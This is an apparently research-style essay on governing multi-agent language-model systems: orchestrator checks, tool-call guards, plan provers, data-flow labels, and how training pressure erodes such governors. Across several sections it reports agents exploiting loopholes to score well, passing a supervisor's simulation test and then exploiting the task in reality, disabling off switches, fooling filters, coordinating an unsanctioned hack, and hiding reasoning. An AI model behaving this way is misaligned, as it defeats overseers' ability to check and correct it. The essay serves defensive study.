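Most delegated work in agents built from language models has no fixed content, like the option "install whatever software the boiler's manufacturer sends". The manager in such an agent is an orchestrator, a language model that turns a request into a plan. It hands parts of the plan to subagents, which are other language models or separate runs of the same one, and combines their results. The subagents act through tools, which are programs that search a database, send an email or edit a file. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) includes a central orchestrator in its definition of agentic AI.

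### One request and four places to read it

Suppose the repair company's office uses an agent like this. An employee asks it to write to every customer whose boiler is due for a check and suggest a time when each is likely to be at home. The orchestrator plans three tasks. One subagent searches the customer file for the names, addresses and customer numbers of customers who are due. Another searches the van's visit log, which lists customer numbers and the hours when nobody came to the door. A third writes the letters. The agent may use both files, but the company's privacy rule forbids any record that links a named person to the hours when their home is empty.

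| Place | What a governor reads there | What it cannot tell from this |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | "Find who is due, find when they are usually in, write letters" | Which details the searches will return |
| The delegated instruction | "List the hours when nobody answered, by customer number" | What the subagent will do with it, and what the others will find |
| The tool call | The exact query and its fields | What the answer is for |
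| The combined result | The finished letters, or a table the orchestrator has put together | What the tools have already done |

A manager-level check covers the plan and the delegated instructions. It can also cover the combined result, because the orchestrator receives that result before anyone else does. If the result is a letter, the governor can read it before it is sent, whereas a finished repair has already been carried out. Tool calls happen at the worker's level, so a manager-level check does not cover them.

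### What changes when options become instructions

An option's policy stays the same unless somebody retrains it, but a delegated task is only text. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant with subagents, calls the interface between orchestrator and subagent "fundamentally a prompt". The subagent interprets this text using its own role and context, and the orchestrator does not need to know how the subagent works internally.

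An orchestrator can omit details that a subagent needs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which an orchestrator asked a subagent to write a program for reviewing contracts. The orchestrator knew that each contract would arrive in a field called "file_data" but left the name out of its instruction. The subagent guessed three other names, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review. A prohibition can be lost in the same way. If the privacy rule appears only in the orchestrator's own instructions, the subagent that searches the visit log does not receive it.

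Orchestrators also add things. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search agents, found that models sometimes put unsupported information into the queries they delegate. News of a failed search can get lost on the way back up, too, unless the subagent reports it explicitly. And the orchestrator may not believe a correct report. One of them rejected a subagent's date for a novel, 2016, because it thought the book had come out in 2022. (The subagent was right.)

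Permissions, by contrast, often pass down without anyone mentioning them. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation, the orchestrator is told that subagents inherit its tools and file access unless a configuration file overrides this. It is also told to make every delegated prompt self-contained. The orchestrator therefore has to restate any limit on the task in the new prompt, while the subagent has the access to exceed that limit by default. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that each further level of delegation leaves more room to depart from the original mandate.

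This also makes it hard to score a delegated task from experience, the way Ascari and colleagues score an option. An orchestrator might never word two instructions identically, and small changes in wording can matter. The governor would therefore first have to sort instructions into types, and it could sort them wrongly.

### Rules that ordinary code can check

Many designers therefore put the check at the tool call, where there is less to interpret. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes this as the shared premise of recent industry products, including ones from Microsoft and Cisco. A model may not comply with a policy it has been told about, so a separate program decides whether to allow each action when the model attempts it.

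In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), such rules have three parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's first example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. Other enforcements stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or make the model reconsider. The program intervenes before each action, after each result and when the agent declares the task finished. Each check is a short function in ordinary code that returns true or false and can use the user's request and everything the agent has done so far.

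Wang and colleagues tested their rules on a programming agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The researchers report a rate of over 90%, which agrees with these counts if one leaves out two kinds of risk, a missing default case and a duplicated key, because the agent's programs did not contain those faults. They inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 (17%) harmless. This isn't a false-alarm rate for everyday work, because every instruction in the test was meant to be risky.

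In a test with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 dangerous cases. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted ten to twenty-five seconds. The results show that short rules can express known dangers and take little time to check. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the test sets' own descriptions of the risks, so the results don't show how many unlisted dangers the rules would catch.

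When a language model wrote the robot's rules instead, 96% of the tasks the rules stopped were dangerous, but the rules stopped only 71% of the dangerous tasks. One rule banned all pouring, which would also prevent the robot from watering houseplants.

Checks in code need not reduce task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on a tool's inputs and on the state of the database can raise it by stopping the agent from silently corrupting data that it needs later. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) measured its own checks of this sort on a customer-service test and found no significant effect.

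In many systems, an agent hands a task to a subagent through a tool call, so a rule could use that call as a trigger. The check is harder to write. Code can easily compare the fields in a database query with a list of forbidden ones, but to judge the instruction "find out when they are usually in", it would have to recognise that this means collecting the hours when people are away. A list of forbidden words would miss most ways of phrasing such a request.

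### A language model as the guard

Another language model can read such an instruction. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses one to guard agents that work on websites. Beforehand, GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into temporal logic, a notation for what must hold before, after or throughout something else. The system splits vague rules into smaller ones, merges duplicates and sorts the rules by the type of action they concern. When the agent proposes an action, the guard retrieves the relevant rules, looks for evidence in the agent's history and decides which of the rules' conditions are true. Code then computes whether each rule holds.

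A broken rule does not automatically block the action, because each rule has a weight that the system learns from examples. The guard compares two possibilities, acting and not acting, and gives each a probability proportional to

exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold).

Suppose acting would break one rule of weight 2 and every other rule holds either way. Acting then gets a probability of 0.12 and not acting 0.88, a difference of −0.76, and the guard blocks the action unless its users have set a very tolerant threshold. With a weight of 0.1, the difference is −0.05, and a threshold of −0.1 would let the same violation pass. Chen and colleagues chose soft weights because automatic extraction makes mistakes, and treating every extracted rule as absolute would cause many false alarms. A company that wants one of its rules to be absolute would have to enforce it outside this calculation.

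For the test, the researchers collected runs on six websites. Some runs were safe, and others were unsafe because the researchers had tampered with the agent or the page. Each cell has two figures, one for each kind of tampering.

| Guard | Correct verdicts | Safe runs flagged | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73% / 76% | 7.6% / 6.6% | 6.3 / 6.7 |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time | 82% / 82% | 18.1% / 15.0% | 75 / 80 |
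| ShieldAgent | 90% / 92% | 5.6% / 4.0% | 31 / 34 |

The structure clearly helps, since the first two guards had the same policy. But a guard that takes half a minute is about ten thousand times as slow as one of AgentSpec's checks, so it suits plans and delegated tasks better than single tool calls.

Verdicts on recorded runs also look better than results in live use. When the guard advised a working agent step by step, the share of successful tasks that complied with the policy rose on every website. On GitLab, a code-sharing site, it rose from 23% to 51%, so about half the successful tasks still broke the policy. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably judge better, but this kind of verdict would still not be a guarantee.

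### Proving a plan before the first tool call

A third approach makes the orchestrator write its plan in a form that code can check. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, have the model write a small program whose states are stages of the task and whose steps are tool calls. Conditions called guards decide which branch to take. An automatic prover then examines every path through the plan before the agent touches any tool. It checks three things:

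- every tool receives inputs it can accept;
- the plan cannot get stuck;
- every path obeys the policy.

The second check requires the guards at each stage to cover every situation that can arise there. In one example, an airline's agent may cancel a booking up to 24 hours old and must otherwise refuse. The guards "at most 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours" cover every case. If the second guard were "more than 48 hours" instead, neither guard would cover a booking made 30 hours ago, and the agent would have no next step.

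Policy rules are logical formulas about the sequence of tool calls. The rule that the agent must make sure no flight has taken off before it cancels a booking is, slightly simplified,

∀c : Cancel  ∃c′ : NoneFlown  (c′ ≺ c ∧ same booking ∧ c′ returned "true"),

where c′ ≺ c means that c′ came before c. The example plan looks up the booking, checks its age and cancels it. The prover rejects this plan because no path includes the check on flights, and it returns the reason so that the model can try again.

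The planner can call sub-plans for standard procedures such as a refund. Each sub-plan has a contract that states what it needs at the start and what it guarantees at the end. Because a sub-plan is as well defined as an option, this restores much of what is lost when the planner delegates in plain words. The prover checks each sub-plan once and then relies on its contract. In a test, sub-plans raised the share of plans that passed from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

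Checking the plan in advance can also enforce some duties. One of the test policies requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Schneider's analysis implies that a governor that only refuses tool calls cannot force the agent to do this, but the prover can reject any plan that omits the step. This works only if the agent follows the plan, which by default it doesn't have to do. He and colleagues added a monitor, written in ordinary code, that checks every tool call against the same formulas and blocks violations. They introduced the parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks.

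| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without any check | 13 | 27 |
| Plan checked by the prover | 10 | 24 |
| The same, with sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with a monitor on tool calls | 0 | 0 |

This is the most direct evidence available on what a check at the manager's level achieves alone in a language-model agent, and the check achieved little. Since nearly all the plans with sub-plans passed the prover, the remaining violations probably came from the model departing from a correct plan. The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they seem, because the monitor blocks exactly what the test counts as a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. They don't report how often the monitor blocked something harmless.

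The plan contributes more to getting the work done, because it shows the agent another way forward when the monitor blocks a call. With Claude Opus 4.6, the full system completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, against 56% for the best of the rival systems, which included AgentSpec. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer attempts at planning, the full system completed 50.8% against AgentSpec's 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a set of long tasks with files and documents, Opus completed 30% without any guard, though most of these runs broke a rule, and only 19% with the full system.

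The monetary cost also depends on the task. Making a new plan at each turn of a conversation raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80. The long tasks needed only one plan each, and the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Acceptable tasks that add up to a forbidden result

Every task that the repair company's orchestrator delegates passes the check. The company needs one list of customers whose boilers are due for service and another of the times when nobody answered the door. Each subagent sees customer numbers and the data for only one list. When the orchestrator joins the lists by customer number, it has a table of named people, their addresses and the hours when their homes are empty. Nobody intended to create this profile, and no single instruction mentions it.

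A governor that judges one instruction at a time can judge each one correctly and still miss a violation. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) attributes such violations to the combination of several steps, which checks on single events don't examine. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies the same problem for privacy, using agents that each hold part of the data. In one task, an agent can match an employee number to a name and department, which is harmless until another agent's answer links private information to the same number. The study grades the agents' replies partly on whether they consider such effects across agents, but an agent can hardly do this reliably without knowing what the others have disclosed.

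He and colleagues found a combination of steps in their airline tests that nobody had planned. A customer wanted to cancel a booking. The agent, which had no guard, first upgraded the booking to business class, which the policy allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled it. It received full marks on the test. Even their formula for cancellations requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class, so the agent could satisfy it by looking up the booking again after the upgrade. The rule would have to refer to the class that the customer originally bought to prevent this.

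Reading the whole plan helps if the plan reveals that the lists will be combined. An instruction to "match names with hours of absence" would alert any competent reader, but one to "suggest a convenient time" might not. The orchestrator may also decide how to join the lists only after receiving them.

### Remedies that reach below the manager

**Permissions attached to tools** limit what a subagent can do, regardless of its instructions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites Progent, a system that restricts tool calls in this way. The company could let the second subagent read the visit log but not the customer file. This protects against a subagent that goes beyond its task, provided that the narrower permission overrides the one it would inherit. The orchestrator could still build the profile, because it receives both subagents' answers. It would be better to give the second subagent,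 instead of the visit log, a tool that returns only a suggested appointment for each customer number. The orchestrator would then never receive the hours of absence.

**Records of data flow** follow information from one agent to the next. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keep a graph of every message, tool call and result, with a link wherever one may have influenced another. Labels spread along the links. If a search result contains customers' names, everything that depends on it carries the label "names" as well. A rule in their notation could then read

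Deny(a) :- Output(a), HasNames(a), HasAbsences(a).

It blocks any output that depends on both kinds of data, no matter how many subagents handled the data in between. Ordinary code makes the decision, typically in under a millisecond.

In one of their tests, several agents answered drug-safety questions together, and a policy limited which of them could query a US Food and Drug Administration database. With the policy only in the prompt, the agents made 40 forbidden queries in 15 runs. With the monitor, they made none and all 15 answers were still correct, but the runs took about 20% longer.

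The method is cautious because the links show what may have had an influence, so a model's message counts as depending on everything before it in the conversation. Under the rule above, a harmless letter that proposes Tuesday at ten would carry both labels, and the monitor would block it unless the company added an exception for suggested times. On a standard test with instructions planted in documents, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. With an older method of tracking information, the agent completed only 33.2%.

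Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the record of events and links is accurate. Shared files could make that record inaccurate. In *AppSci-Bench*, each call to a subagent starts a new conversation, but files in the workspace remain. If one subagent saves a list of absences there and another reads it through a program that the monitor does not observe, the label is lost.

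**Checking the combined result** is the only one of these remedies that a manager-level governor can apply with what it already sees. If the result is a table, code can look for a column of names next to a column of hours. If it is a letter, a language model has to read it, with the error rates of such guards. The text may also not show what data it was based on. "We suggest Tuesday at ten, since you are usually out on other mornings" reveals the customer's habits without resembling a record. The shorter "we suggest Tuesday at ten" may rest on the same data without revealing any of it.

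This check also comes too late, because the orchestrator has already joined the two lists and the privacy rule forbids the joined record itself, even if no one sends it. If the third subagent posts each letter as soon as it writes it, the governor never receives a combined result to read.

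## Whether the check holds when the agent is optimised against it

In the boiler letters example, nobody wanted the private profile, and no part of the agent had learned to get it past the governor. Training can teach an agent to get such plans past the governor without anyone intending it. The agent tries many plans and repeats those that earn reward and pass the check, including any that the check passes by mistake. This tendency is known as optimisation pressure.

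### Five premises

The case for trusting a manager-level check under such pressure has five premises:

1. The governor is separate from the agent.
2. Nobody trains it on the task reward.
3. It sees every relevant decision.
4. Its specification is correct.
5. The worker does what the approved label says.

If all five are true, training can only make the manager better at choosing among acceptable options. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for single actions. Its perfect filter keeps the agent inside the largest set of states from which it can stay safe, much like the set W for options, and never changes an action that would keep the agent there. Because the filter has no errors for training to exploit, the agent stays safe under every policy that any learning algorithm tries. The best policy it can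 learn, run through the filter, also gets as much reward as the best safe policy.

In one set of experiments, a simulated car drove between pillars to a goal or circled at speed inside four walls. One filter simulated each proposed action and what the car could do afterwards, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. It let no violations through in five training runs on each task. A second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, let some violations through, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that had no filter.

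The premises can fail in different ways, and each failure leaves a different guarantee standing.

Separating the governor from the orchestrator can fail even if nobody tampers with the code. If both are copies of the same language model, they probably share blind spots, so the governor will often miss harms that the orchestrator missed. The check still works only where it uses ordinary code and data the agent cannot write, such as readings from a tracker bolted into the van.

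The second premise fails if the company adjusts the governor whenever it loses a repair because of a refusal. These adjustments train the governor to approve more, and only rules outside its adjustable part still constrain the manager. Not training the governor on the task reward prevents this, but the governor still makes errors, and the manager can learn to exploit them.

Suppose the worker can also accept jobs from neighbours at the customer's door. The governor's guarantee then covers only the jobs that the manager assigns. If a job earns the same reward either way, training will tend to make the worker accept jobs at the door that the governor would refuse.

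Training also makes gaps in a written rule matter more, because it changes how often the agent uses them. An untrained manager might send the van down the lane by the school's back gate once in fifty trips. A manager trained to finish repairs may use that lane every morning once the governor has closed the faster road. It still complies with the rule as written, because the van stays off map segment 114.

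If the fifth premise fails, the governor still controls which labels it approves, how often and in what order. It can guarantee that each district gets half the assignments, but not what the van does after receiving them.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose the governor wrongly passes 1% of bad plans and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* bad plans passes is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If a check wrongly approves 1% of bad plans, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad plan passes is about 5% after five attempts, 50% after 69 and 87% after 200. The repair van's manager, making eight proposals a day, would need 25 working days to make 200. A language model can draft that many in an afternoon. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lowers the chance to 18% for 200 attempts, but it is about 87% again after 2,000.

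The governor's errors are rarely independent, which can make the check stronger or weaker. If the governor always gives the same verdict on the same plan, submitting that plan 200 times is no more likely to get it approved than submitting it once. But if the governor misses a whole type of plan, such as any request for "a convenient time", the agent can keep using that type after discovering it once. A manager that learns from each refusal can also get plans past the governor more often than one that guesses at random.

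When He and colleagues' prover rejects a plan, it returns the reason so that the model can try again. Any plan that passes satisfies the formulas, so retrying is safe to the extent that the formulas are right. If a language model judges the plans instead, retrying becomes a search for plans that the judge wrongly accepts.

A cap of five attempts per decision keeps the risk near 5% for that decision, but over 40 such decisions the manager still makes 200 attempts. The cap therefore needs a second rule that sends repeated refusals to a person, who has to spend time reviewing many harmless ones.

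### Overrated options

A learned safety score also tends to overrate the highest-scoring option, even when its errors average zero. Suppose ten routes all have a true safety of 0.90, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The top route ranks first only because of its error. On average, its score is about 1.5 standard deviations too high, at 0.946. With 100 routes, the top score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too high, at 0.975.

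*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. In one example from the paper, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, the best-looking of three equal alternatives is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations. The effect is smaller when the alternatives differ in true value, because it then takes a large error to lift a poor option above a good one. A correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) confirms the smaller effect with new figures.

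The governor that Jin and colleagues built for their car has this problem when no lane passes its threshold, because it then picks the lane with the lowest estimated risk. A threshold has a similar weakness, even if the manager ignores the scores and chooses by reward. With a threshold of 0.95, each of the equally safe routes has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 39% for ten routes and over 99% for a hundred. The company would then believe it had found a route with a safety of 0.95, though none exists.

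Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what was likely beforehand. For normal distributions, the corrected score is

m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where *m* is the average safety of such routes, τ is the standard deviation of their true safety and σ is that of the errors. With m = 0.90 and τ = σ = 0.03, a score of 0.96 becomes 0.93. A route that the van has seldom driven has a larger σ, so its score moves further towards the average.

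To use the formula, somebody has to estimate τ and σ from trips with known results. The governor will also refuse some routes whose high scores were accurate. And the correction assumes that errors fall on options at random, but a trained manager may favour the options that have them.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts the best-known experiment on this in machine learning, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimised against a learned reward model, a program that predicts human approval. As they optimised harder, the predicted approval kept rising, while the true score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* cautions that the "true" score came from a second reward model standing in for people.

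Manheim and Garrabrant separated four variants of Goodhart's law, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a governor. The regressional variant arises because choosing the highest of ten scores favours options whose scores were raised by luck. In the extremal variant, a critic trained on ordinary mornings scores a route in deep snow, where its past accuracy is a poor guide. The causal variant would appear if the worker improved its record by reporting "pipe mended" sooner without mending anything sooner. In the adversarial variant, the agent searches for whatever the governor gets wrong.

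Optimising harder against a check does not always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, which found that when a system selects among finished answers, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A constant error in the scores does not harm this selection, because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but it does affect a governor that uses a threshold. If every score is 0.05 too high, a threshold of 0.80 admits options with a true safety of 0.75, though further search does not increase the error.

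*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows for particular families of distributions that the outcome of strong selection depends on how common very large errors are relative to very good results. As large errors become more common, strong selection first becomes useless and then harmful. Errors in a safety score cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not apply to them exactly, but a few large errors can have a similar effect. Suppose a critic is accurate to within a few hundredths on almost every route but gives 0.99 to one whose true safety is 0.05. A manager choosing among three routes may never encounter this error, but an orchestrator that can write a million different instructions has many more chances to encounter one like it.

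*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that a changed prompt raised a model's score for giving the right reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score correlates with real quality early in training, but a model can later learn to score well without meeting the actual goal.

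Frontier agents now show such behaviour in practice. METR, which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model on the same test setup (METR, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably but is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

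### The slow route that became fast

The school road is open after 15:00, and the company gives the manager a "slow route" option for those hours. With this option, the van drives the kilometre past the school at 20 km/h, which takes three minutes. The governor tests the option and permits it.

The company then trains the manager and the worker together, with a reward for each finished repair. On some trips the worker happens to drive at 30 km/h and saves a minute. Over many days the saved time allows extra repairs, so training reinforces the faster driving, and the worker speeds up to 40 km/h. Because "slow route" now leads to more repairs, the manager picks it more often. The governor approves every trip because the label has not changed. The rule and the governor are also unchanged, and the manager may have no information about the van's speed.

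Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) studied this kind of change in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*. Their simplest model is a two-player game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. The reward depends only on whether the button is the right one for the shape, so the players can earn the full reward whether they use the words with their ordinary meanings or with those meanings reversed.

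Suppose the instructor sends the ordinary word with probability *i* and the executor obeys its ordinary meaning with probability *e*. Jacob and colleagues prove that if

i + e < 1,

training both players together leads to the reversed code. With i = 0.3 and e = 0.6, for example, the executor starts out mostly obedient. But the instructor's wrong habit is further from an even chance than the executor's right one, so it prevails, and "push red" ends up meaning blue.

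They also trained agents on a strategy game in which an instructor picks one of 500 English sentences and an executor moves the army. Both first imitated human players and then trained together to win. Under the original rules, their win rate rose from 30.3% to 65.7%, and to 86.9% with three times as much training. But when told to build swordsmen, the executor sometimes built spearmen, which were slightly stronger overall. A governor that checked only the instructions would not have detected this, because every instruction was still one of the same 500 sentences.

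Sharing an executor among several instructors reduced the drift. Each instructor played a version of the game with different rules, so a private code that suited one could fail with another. The win rate on the original rules was 76.5% with the standard amount of training. The probabilities of building a unit other than the one named, summed over unit types, fell from 2.98 to 1.98. Sharing clearly did not remove the drift in the strategy game, although a similar arrangement provably does so in the two-player game if the executor starts out mostly obedient and the instructors start out alike.

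Joint training can also bring a command closer to its ordinary meaning. In *Building Open-Ended Embodied Agent via Language-Policy Bidirectional Adaptation* (2024), a language model turned commands into goals for a game character. After joint training, the goals for "Stop!" also included covering no distance. The paper treats such changes as improvements, but a safety score based on the old goals would still need rechecking because the character now responds differently to the same command.

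### What an agent learns when something changes its actions

A governor that replaces the agent's choices also changes the experience from which the agent learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a model of this situation, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one function to an ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the environment receives action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. Without a governor, this is simply the probability that the policy gives to *a*. A governor that removes forbidden options sets their probability to zero and rescales the others. Because the function takes the whole policy as its input, the model also covers a supervisor who tests how the agent would behave somewhere else before letting it act.

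How an agent responds to the check depends on how it learns. Many methods learn the value Q(s, a) by temporal-difference learning, where the target is the reward just received plus γ times an estimate of the value of the next state, s′. Langlois and Everitt compare three methods that estimate this value differently with a fourth that does not use such an estimate.

- **Q-learning** uses the highest value of any action in *s′*, including actions that the governor would block.
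- **Virtual Sarsa** uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, as though nothing would change it.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that the environment actually receives next, after any change.
- **Evolution strategies** try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that the first two converge to the best policy for a world without a governor. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions but ignores any intervention on its present choice. It can therefore learn to reach states where the governor has less power, for instance by disabling an off switch. In some environments, however, it has no stable solution. Evolution strategies can also learn to reach such states, and can shape the policy itself so that it does not trigger the governor. *Discovering Agents* (2022) later refined the model's diagram to show that a decision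 can depend on the state but not on the result of the modification.

The proof that Q-learning converges requires the agent to take every action in every state repeatedly. A governor that always blocks the school road prevents this, so the manager's estimate for that road would stay at its initial value.

### An agent that behaves well only in simulation

The main experiment in the paper is a game in which the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the task earns 1 point in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first tests what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. One time in ten, the game sends the agent to the setting it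 didn't choose.

| Learning rule | Place chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and is stopped | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and is stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rules of the game, under which an agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. All 100 training runs of each method ended with the behaviour in the table, so every evolution strategies run produced a policy that passed the supervisor's test and then did what the test was meant to prevent. Langlois and Everitt consider the two methods with the lowest reward arguably the most desirable, because those methods' failed attempts make the flaw in the task obvious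 to the supervisor.

Ignoring interventions is not always desirable. In one further game, the agent could disable an off switch. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two methods disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A van that ignored its governor in the same way might also fail to learn that rough roads damage its steering.

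These games have only a handful of states, and they show only that the learning rule matters. Langlois and Everitt also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter on its actions.

### Training with the governor, without it, or with a penalty

When the governor is present during training, what the manager learns depends heavily on whether the log records the action it proposed or the action that was carried out. Suppose the manager proposes the school road and the governor sends the van by the ring road. If the log records "ring road" with the result, Q-learning learns the value of the ring road and ignores the governor. If the log records "school road" with the same result, the governor is in effect part of the environment, and even Q-learning adapts to it. Langlois and Everitt make this point about the whisky, which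 Q-learning would have learned to avoid if the log had recorded the agent's intended moves.

If the company adds the governor after training, the manager has had no chance to learn its weaknesses. The governor may still misjudge some plans by chance, and it will refuse more often because the manager has not learned which plans it rejects. This protection ends if the company keeps training the manager on its daily trips.

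Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the difference with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. Their filter used a model of the drone's motion to make unsafe commands safe with the smallest possible correction. In the protected versions, the filter was active during training, each flight started from a safe state, and the reward was reduced by the square of the correction multiplied by a weight. The highest possible return was 250.

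| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violations penalised | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

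Training with the filter almost eliminated violations during training and slightly improved the final flight, although the differences in the second column are small compared with the variation between runs. On a real drone, the return rose by up to 20%. With a light penalty, however, the controller came to depend on the filter and could barely fly without it. A heavier penalty restored its ability to fly, but every version still broke the limits once the filter was removed.

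This filter calculated the drone's motion from a good model and had few errors to exploit, so the experiment tests whether the agent depends on the filter more than whether it evades it. An agent can evade a governor only if the governor misses some violations. Suppose a repair is worth 1 if the agent takes the ring road and 1.5 if it takes either of two forbidden shortcuts. The governor always catches one shortcut and always misses the other.

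| What the manager proposes | Reward without a penalty | Reward with a penalty of 0.5 for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut that the governor catches | 1, by the ring road | 0.5 |
| Shortcut that the governor misses | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The penalty stops the manager from proposing the shortcut that the governor catches, but it does not make the other shortcut less attractive. Refusals fall to zero, and the company may wrongly conclude that the manager has learned the rule. Q-learning does not prevent this either, because changes to rewards affect what it learns, even though changes to actions do not. If the log records only the road that the van took, the penalty for the refused shortcut is assigned to the ring road instead.

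### Remedies and their costs

The company could freeze the worker, so that "slow route" keeps the meaning that the governor tested. Ascari and colleagues met this condition in LogiCity, where each option was a fixed routine. Results from the strategy game of Jacob and colleagues suggest how much freezing might reduce performance. Agents won 30.3% of games with imitation alone and 65.7% with joint training, but this gap overstates the effect of freezing the worker, because the instructor also stopped learning in the imitation-only condition. The manager can still find flaws in a frozen worker. If the worker takes a forbidden shortcut only when it rains, the manager can learn to choose "slow route" on rainy days. A frozen worker also still behaves differently when the streets change.

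If the worker has to keep learning, the company can certify it again after each update, because the old safety scores no longer describe it. To show with 95% confidence that an option breaks a rule on fewer than 1% of trips, the company needs 299 independent test trips without a violation. At eight trips a day, this takes more than seven weeks for one option. A simulator is much faster, but a policy like the one that evolution strategies found would pass a test in simulation. Repeated certification also gives unsafe versions more chances to pass by luck. A worker with a violation rate of exactly 1% passes the test 5% of the time. If the company retrains and retests until some version passes, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty such workers will be certified, although none of them should be. The company therefore has to count failed versions and make the test stricter after each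 one.

One easy way to keep the governor's signal out of training is to remove the penalty for refusals, as recent systems do. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy trains through the filter, but its reward contains no safety term. The filter also keeps learning, from stored cases that were unsafe or borderline. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise uses one filter in both training and operation, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. In both systems, the policy still experiences what happens when the filter intervenes. This is a reasonable compromise when the filter checks physical movement against a good model. It is riskier when the governor is a language model reading plans, because such a governor makes more mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit.

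A stricter version trains the manager with no governor at all. In the drone results, this led to violations in most training steps, so it is acceptable only in a simulator. The governor's signal can also return when engineers choose which manager to release. If they train ten and release the one with the fewest refusals, they have optimised against the governor through selection. METR raised a related concern about language models. It welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to conceal intentions, but warned that if later models showed far fewer faults, they might have learned to evade detection.

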